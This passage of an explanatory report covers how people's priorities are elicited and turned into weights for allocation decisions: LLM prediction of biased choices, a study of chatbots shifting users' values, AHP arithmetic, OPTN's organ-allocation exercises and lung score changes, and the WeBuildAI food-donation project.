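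In the heart transplant study, language models given a participant's earlier choices and explanations predicted that person's choices no better than a weighted sum did. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave models each participant's age, sex and other background details, along with a transcript of an earlier conversation. The transcript made predictions significantly more accurate in several tasks but not all. The models also reproduced the biases in people's choices, and models from the GPT-4 family did so better than GPT-5.

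An accurate forecast of a person's choices may therefore reflect their biases as well as their values. If an official would choose differently when the same housing policy was worded differently, a model could predict both choices correctly and still fail to identify which one the official would endorse. Accurate prediction is useful for deciding which questions to ask, but it doesn't justify skipping them.

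### A neutral conversation that shifted people's priorities

Another problem with eliciting priorities through conversation is that talking to the model may affect them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this in *Deflecting the Value Compass* by randomly assigning 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, with 50 people in each.

Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real request for advice, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The requests came from a person offered a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live, a teenager whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and a young man planning to leave a household that depended on him. In all three, personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. The researchers varied the order of the requests and of three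 versions of the questionnaire.

Only the second round involved AI. Three groups discussed the request with a model for five messages or ten minutes, whichever came first. The prompt described the model as a "thinking partner", named no values and instructed it not to recommend anything. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing. The control group saw the same screen but read a fixed text that restated the considerations already in the request. Participants then wrote their advice and filled in the second questionnaire.

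The questionnaire came from a standard instrument in which people say how much they resemble various short portraits, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into four broad sets of values. Openness to change covers independence and new experiences, and self-enhancement covers achievement and status. Conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people. To separate priorities from a general habit of giving high or low ratings, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating. Their main measure was

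personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2,

where 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about the first two sets. A positive score means that personal values rank higher than social ones. To find the effect of a conversation, they took each group's change from the first questionnaire to the second and subtracted the control group's change.

| Model | Shift towards personal focus | Shift in standard deviations |
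|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

All the groups started with a social focus, and the three that talked to a model shifted to a personal one. They shifted mostly because participants rated self-enhancement, or personal success, as more important than before. Participants didn't report caring much less about others.

In the third round, everyone spent about six minutes giving advice on a new request without AI. The differences from the control group had then fallen to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the shift had receded by the next task. But the three conversation groups had not fully returned to their starting points. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 between the second and third questionnaires, while the control group's rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing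 came from the control group's rise.

The cause is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on the individualistic leanings that other researchers have found in them. But the conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text and gave people more opportunity to think about the problem. A time-matched control group that reflected without AI would help separate these explanations. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but how much they reused did not explain who shifted. Their opinions of the AI did not explain it either, so asking people whether they trusted or liked it would not reveal who had been affected.

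### When the instrument changes the answer

If a system talks with an official and then estimates their weights, the estimates may reflect both the official's usual priorities and the effect of the conversation. Suppose the official begins with weights of 0.60 for total benefit, 0.30 for equality and 0.10 for need, which favour policy A. If a discussion of families in desperate circumstances moves 0.05 from total benefit to need, policy C becomes the best by a small margin. Under the original weights, C scores less than 0.01 below A, so this error is harmless. A larger shift or a wider gap between policies could make it serious. Averaging the results of repeated conversations might not remove the error, because all three models moved people in the same direction.

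The experiment measured broad personal values after advice about private lives. It didn't measure how people weigh equality against need in a public policy, where the effect could be smaller, larger or in another direction. Still, the result is evidence that a model can influence people even when it recommends nothing. Every response includes some considerations and omits others, and this selection, along with the space given to each consideration, can alter what seems important.

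The difficulty of the questions can also change what people choose next. Pilli and Nallur had 1,648 people make one of six well-known decisions through a chatbot, which first asked about their preferences on an unrelated subject. Some people answered simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare several artists, each described by reference to earlier ones, and remember the details.

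The harder questions made people more sensitive to wording in two of the three framing tasks. In one, participants chose between a safe and a risky plan, and the effect of how the plans were described was 0.21 after easy questions and 0.73 after hard ones, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the other, participants chose between public transport and a car, and the effect of a message about the environment was 0.23 after easy questions and 0.57 after hard ones. The evidence for this second increase is weaker because the margins of error overlap. The preference for keeping an existing arrangement did not depend on how hard the questions were, even in a task about allocating a budget.

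These results matter for any tool that asks a long series of difficult questions, with or without a language model. A tired official may be influenced more by how the final choice is worded. But an official's answers can also change for good reason, for example because the conversation reminds them of a group that the policies neglect. A change should affect the recommendation if the official still agrees with it after the conversation and can explain what they had overlooked.

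### Possible remedies

Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring priorities before the interaction, using a separate method, or asking again later. They did not test whether any of these improves recommendations, but their experiment gives some indication of how each might work.

The researchers needed the first questionnaire to see how far each group moved. A housing tool could similarly show the official several pairs of policies before any discussion and save the answers. These answers would be free of the model's influence, but they might be hasty or based on a misunderstanding. The measurement itself may also have an effect, since the control group's scores rose without any conversation. The early answers are therefore best used to detect change, without assuming they are correct.

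As another precaution, the official could have the model explain the options but give the answers that determine the weights on a fixed form. The control group moved less, which suggests that fixed text influences people less than a live exchange does. But a form won't remove the model's influence if the official fills it in immediately after talking to the model, as the participants in the experiment did.

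Bose and colleagues recommend letting users see and correct the profile that the system has inferred, but they did not test this safeguard. ValuePilot's participants could revise their ratings after the practice questions, but the trial was not designed to test whether this made the ratings more accurate. People may also fail to notice mistakes. Most participants in the experiment by Hall and colleagues accepted a moral rating that the researchers had secretly reversed. An official may approve a plausible list of weights just as readily, particularly while still influenced by the conversation that produced it.

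A correction screen would be a better test if it showed the trade-offs that the profile implies. For example, it could state that, under the estimated weights, a gain of 0.05 in total benefit makes up for a loss of 0.1 in equality, and then offer two policies that differ by those amounts. The official could disagree with that trade-off without judging whether a weight of 0.30 was right. The system should also include some trade-offs in which, under those weights, the gain is too small to make up for the loss, to check that the official isn't simply agreeing with everything.

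Asking again later has the most support, because the differences between the groups had disappeared by the next task. But that task also involved a new subject, so the experiment can't show whether the passage of time or the change of subject removed them. An official who keeps working on the same housing decision may be influenced for longer. Waiting also can't be relied on to undo deliberate persuasion. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none.

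Later answers may also differ because people sometimes change their answers without a conversation, as participants in the kidney studies did. A trial could randomly assign officials to a conversation or a fixed form and ask both groups to compare the same policies beforehand, immediately afterwards and a week later. The form group would show how often answers change without a conversation. Any additional change in the conversation group would be the effect of the model, and the final comparison would show how much of that effect remained after a week.

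## Case reports from organ and food allocation

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for matching donor organs with patients in the United States. Its older rules put patients into categories with sharp boundaries, like the 68 tiers for hearts. OPTN has been trying to replace them with "continuous distribution", which gives each patient a single score. The score is a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected survival and distance, so someone has to choose the weights.

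OPTN chose the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, to collect opinions on organ allocation. Alcorn reports in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* that OPTN had run three AHP exercises, for lungs, kidneys and pancreases, and planned two more, for livers and hearts.

### The analytic hierarchy process

A person compares values two at a time and says which is more important and by what ratio, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the housing official says total benefit is three times as important as equality and four times as important as need, and equality is twice as important as need. Each number in the table is the ratio of the row value's importance to the column value's importance.

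| | Total benefit | Equality | Need | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Equality | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Need | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.14 |

The official gives only the three numbers above the diagonal, and the three below it are their reciprocals. If *M* is this matrix, the method looks for weights *w* that satisfy

*Mw* = *λw*

for the largest possible number *λ*. With three values, there is a shortcut that gives the same result. Multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.29, 0.87 and 0.50, then divide each by their total, 3.66. With the resulting weights, policy A scores 0.69, C 0.66 and B 0.59, so the system recommends A.

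The official's answers don't quite fit together. If benefit is three times as important as equality, and equality is twice as important as need, benefit should be six times as important as need, not four. With perfectly consistent answers, *λ* would equal the number of values, *n*. Here it is 3.018, and the consistency index is

(*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1) = 0.018/2 = 0.009.

Dividing this index by 0.58, the average for randomly filled three-value matrices, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.02. By convention, analysts accept ratios up to 0.10.

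The consistency ratio is only a warning, because the method produces weights from any answers. Suppose the official had said that need was four times as important as total benefit, and left the other two answers unchanged. The three answers would then form a cycle, but the method would still give weights of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41, with need highest. The consistency ratio would be 1.06, slightly worse than the average for random answers.

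The scale can also make a careful person look inconsistent. Someone who thinks benefit is five times as important as equality, and equality five times as important as need, should rate benefit as 25 times as important as need. But the scale stops at 9, and answering 9 gives a consistency ratio of 0.10, the conventional limit.

### The kidney exercise of 2022

Between January and March 2022, 431 people took part in OPTN's kidney prioritization exercise, which was open to the public. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 65 per cent of them worked in transplant hospitals and 25 per cent in related professions. The patient group, which included recipients' relatives, made up 10 per cent, and the general public about 1 per cent.

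Participants compared eight attributes, each described as a type of patient. For every pair, they said which should have more influence on a patient's place in the queue for a kidney, and rated how much more on the scale from 1 to 9. The table shows how many of its seven comparisons each attribute won overall.

| Attribute | Patient described | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Has no way of receiving dialysis | 7 |
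| Candidate biology | Extremely difficult to match | 6 |
| Access for children | Is under 18 | 4, and 1 split |
| Access for living donors | Once donated an organ | 4, and 1 split |
| Survival after transplant | Excellent match for a long-lasting kidney | 3 |
| Waiting time | Has waited 10 to 15 years, for example | 2 |
| Safety net | Needs a kidney after a liver transplant | 1 |
| Placement efficiency | Is a short drive from the donor hospital | 0 |

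The overall preferences contained no cycles, and the only split was between children and past living donors. Weights varied between professional groups, patients and the public, but medical urgency also ranked first and placement efficiency last in the average of the groups' rankings.

Larkin gives the combined weights in two versions. The first counts every participant equally, so it mostly reflects the views of hospital staff. The second counts six groups equally, so the general public, about four of the 431 participants, has the same influence as about 280 hospital professionals. A couple of unusual answers from the public could noticeably change this version. Neither version is a good estimate of what Americans think, and Larkin warns committees that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey".

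Combining answers can also hide disagreement. The usual way to combine ratios is the geometric mean. If half a group says children are nine times as important as past donors, and the other half says the reverse, the result is 1, the same as if everyone considered them equally important. Larkin notes that differences within groups are one reason many comparisons produced moderate preferences or an equal balance, and advises committees to look for comparisons on which people disagreed.

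These checks concern differences between people. Larkin reports no consistency ratios for individual participants and describes no procedure for correcting or excluding those whose own answers were inconsistent. Participants were asked for 28 comparisons, and seven well-chosen ones are enough to determine eight weights, so the extra answers could have been used to check consistency. The lack of cycles in the overall results is only weak evidence that individuals were consistent, because their contradictions can cancel out in a group. A committee member reading the results therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects firm views and how much reflects careless or unsettled answers.

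### What the weights mean

The most serious criticism of the exercise is that it asked participants how much more important one attribute was than another without stating the attributes' full ranges, which swing weighting specifies. The patient descriptions usually gave the top of a scale but left participants to imagine the bottom.

Participants choosing between a patient with no access to dialysis and one who has waited 10 to 15 years aren't told how long the first patient has waited. A participant who imagines eight years may choose that patient more readily than one who imagines a few weeks, even if they have the same values. OPTN ran into this problem four days after the exercise opened, and changed the description of the nearby patient to explain that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. Participants who had already answered might have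 imagined a much smaller difference in distance.

The relative weight of need and equality depends on what the housing official's ratios refer to. A point of need counts for about 0.6 times as much as a point of equality if the ratios refer to the full scales from 0 to 1, but about 1.4 times as much if they refer only to the differences among the three policies.

Participants' comments reveal other difficulties. Some pointed out that children usually have a long life expectancy, so choosing between a child and a patient with excellent expected survival partly compares an attribute with itself. One wanted to give children priority for the best kidneys and hard-to-match adults priority for the rest. Several thought that distance should matter more for lower-quality kidneys, which deteriorate more on a long journey. A score with one fixed weight for each attribute can't represent these views.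 It would need weights that vary with the kidney, or combined attributes.

Other comments show that the same answer can have different causes. One participant gave medical urgency a low priority because hospitals could manipulate it, which is a judgement about the reliability of the data. Some favoured past donors because they thought donors had earned a kidney, and others because they thought the promise of priority encourages people to donate. If evidence showed that the promise did not encourage donation, only the second group would have a reason to change their answers. Another participant objected that the child was now over 18, and seems to have misunderstood a description.

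The exercise gave participants specific descriptions such as "has waited 10 to 15 years", which are much clearer than the names of values, such as "waiting time". But participants compared types of patient without seeing how different weights would affect deaths or transplant rates, whereas the heart study asked people to compare system-wide results.

The usual reply is that the exercise informs a committee and doesn't set policy. As Larkin describes the intended process, the Kidney Committee, whose members had also completed the exercise, would consider the public's answers alongside its own priorities and the legal requirements. After choosing some sets of weights for analysts to simulate, it would write a proposal for public comment.

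This is a good reply to the charge that unclear weights lead directly to bad policy, because a simulation shows consequences that the questions left out, and the committee can then change the weights. It does less to justify the numbers, because even if it is useful to know that participants gave medical urgency a high priority and proximity a low one, a ranking and comments could have provided most of that information, and the exact ratios may be meaningless. Letting the committee change the weights also makes it harder to claim that the final policy represents the community's values, since people outside the committee cannot easily tell how much the exercise affected it.

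### From opinions to simulations

The Kidney Committee went on to run simulations. According to OPTN's presentation, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*, the first round tested extreme cases and the next would examine finer differences. Testing extremes first is sensible because it shows which weights materially affect the results before anyone argues over their exact size.

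*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to speed up simulation by combining it with machine learning and optimisation. A program learns from simulated policies how the results depend on the weights, so a committee can quickly see the trade-offs between policies. The optimisation step searches for weights that produce the results the committee wants. OPTN used this work in designing its lung policy.

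In the analytic hierarchy process, people state weights and discover the consequences later. With optimisation, a committee can instead decide which consequences it prefers and let the program find the weights, which need no meaning of their own. The committee still has to decide how many extra miles of travel are worth one fewer death, but it faces that question directly. The result depends on the simulation being right, including its assumptions about whether hospitals will accept the organs they are offered.

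### The lung score

Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

| Part of the score | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
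| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

A patient who is likely to die soon without a transplant scores highly on the first line. Biological difficulty covers blood type, height, and antibodies that make a patient likely to reject many donors' lungs. The round numbers in the 2023 score suggest that people negotiated them rather than copied them from a calculation.

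Early results are encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review published in February 2026, reports that more patients received transplants and fewer died waiting, with no loss of short-term survival after the operation. Access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with antibodies against many donors. Patients with blood type O, those with the most antibodies and those at hospitals cautious about accepting lungs still did worse than others.

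These studies compare periods before and after the change. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant*, for example, covers 6,398 transplants and compares patients listed in the year before March 2023 with those listed in the following 19 months. Other changes during that time, such as a larger supply of usable lungs, could account for part of the improvement. The studies also can't show whether the public exercise helped, because any reasonable set of weights without sharp geographic boundaries might have produced similar gains.

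Blood type O shows why a score needs correction after it comes into use. Patients with type O can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can often accept those lungs too. OPTN adjusted the points for blood type in September 2023, six months after the score took effect. Two years later, the Lung Committee was still looking for ways to improve access for type O patients (OPTN, 2025). The problem was in how the points for blood type affected who received transplants, so asking people again how much biological disadvantage mattered would not have revealed it.

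### The change to the lung weights

The lung score also seemed to make organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, skip patients at the top of the list more often. They sometimes do this when, for instance, a lung could go to waste. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that the practice had risen since the score took effect. The score sent lungs farther and involved more hospitals, which may have made skipping patients more tempting.

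HRSA directed OPTN to act, and in November the Lung Committee presented simulations to OPTN's Board of Directors. According to the record of the meeting (OPTN, 2025), raising the weight on placement efficiency above 15 per cent was associated with more deaths on the waiting list. A weight of 15 per cent, combined with a new formula for converting distance into points, reduced travel and avoided most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O, but short patients remained vulnerable.

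New figures showed that out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen almost to its earlier level, and the committee had had little time for modelling. Its members unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the system at that point. They then voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that the 15 per cent option was the most responsible if the Board decided it had to act immediately. The Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

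Adding five percentage points to the weight on placement efficiency made its full range count for 64 per cent as much as the full range of waiting-list survival, up from 40 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because OPTN replaced the formula for distance at the same time, so a point of "placement efficiency" no longer means what it did. The other parts of the score shrank in proportion, which left the trade-offs among them unchanged.

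No one repeated the prioritisation exercise to justify the new weight. The Board was responding to a practical failure that no exercise about values could have measured, and it had reason to act if organisations were ignoring the rules. But in setting the new weight, the Board also judged how much risk to patients was acceptable in return for a simpler system, and it did so before the public could comment.

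When OPTN opened the change to comment in May 2026, directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington asked OPTN to suspend it, arguing that it would make access depend more on where patients live. Other opponents said that the Lung Committee had unanimously opposed the change, but they left out the committee's conditional vote. One transplant professional, Neeraj Sinha, first criticised the change and then partly defended it. He suggested that a greater weight on distance might give hospitals less reason to wait until patients are extremely ill before listing them. That would be a benefit, but the existing data don't yet test whether hospitals would respond this way.

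There is still little evidence on the effects. RT Magazine reports that a study of 3,917 lung candidates found that location still affected access to lungs under the 2023 score, before the weight on distance increased. In June 2026, a Board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, to help judge the lung change. HRSA replied that it was still developing them, according to OPTN (2026). The emergency change expires twelve months after taking effect, in May 2027, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

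### Kidneys, livers and hearts

The kidney proposal that Larkin expected in 2023 did not arrive on schedule. By the end of that year, OPTN (2023) reported to its Board that many commenters on the project wanted more attention to efficiency and to the growing number of donated kidneys that went unused. Participants in the 2022 exercise had ranked placement efficiency last, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The exercise described efficiency only as a short drive from the hospital, so participants could say whether nearby patients should come before others, but not whether they wanted a system that wastes fewer kidneys.

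In July 2025, HRSA paused work on new continuous distribution policies. Several Board members objected, and one asked why HRSA had consulted the previous Board about a pause but only informed the new one. According to OPTN (2025), HRSA said the pause would end based on progress rather than on a set date. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, attributed the pause mainly to a shortage of money and staff time while OPTN dealt with urgent safety problems. To resume, OPTN would have to submit plans for reducing out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and for monitoring the next organ to move to continuous distribution.

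As of June 2026, kidneys, livers and hearts had not moved to continuous distribution. The newest documents about it on OPTN's list of policy projects were a kidney paper from winter 2025 and liver and heart updates from summer 2024. More than four years after the kidney exercise, no policy based on it had taken effect. If OPTN resumes the work, it will have to decide whether opinions collected in 2022, before the lung score revealed these problems, are still a suitable starting point.

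### WeBuildAI and donated food

A project in Pittsburgh gave participants a much closer look at the models built from their answers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose a local organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but a recipient farther away may serve poorer people or have gone weeks without a donation.

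The researchers worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Participants first considered which attributes should matter, such as travel time, poverty, access to food, the size of the recipient organisation and the time since its last donation. Each participant then built two models of their own judgement. For one, they compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned weights from their choices. For the other, they wrote a rule that assigned points to the attributes. The researchers showed participants how both models worked, and each participant chose the one that represented them better.

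This step addresses a weakness of the kidney exercise. Larkin describes no stage at which participants in that exercise checked a model of their own priorities. Someone who sees that their model ignores poverty can object before it affects a decision. Most participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, but the experiment with secretly reversed moral ratings showed that confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

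For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The program combined the rankings by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a recipient more points the higher it appears on each list. If two models rank three recipients A, C, B and a third ranks them B, C, A, A gets four points, C three and B two. Participants decided how much influence each group should have, and gave the most to the organisation's staff. The system then showed staff a shortlist of recipients with an explanation of the recommendations, and a person made the final choice.

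Voting avoids averaging weights that may mean different things to different people, but it discards information about how much higher each model rates one recipient than another. A recipient gets the same extra point whether a participant's model rates it slightly better or far better.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations. It sent more food to poorer areas than staff had, without making volunteers travel farther on average. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in staff decisions, which the organisation could discuss whether or not it used the software. The comparison assumes that recipients would have accepted the food and volunteers would have made the deliveries. Staff may also have known things that the records left out, such as a broken refrigerator or a recipient that was closed that day.

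The published results come from these past donations and from interviews, not from a trial in which staff used the recommendations every day. They show that people without technical training can build and examine models of their own priorities for a real allocation problem, but not whether staff would follow the recommendations for long or whether participants would still endorse their models after seeing where months of donations had gone.
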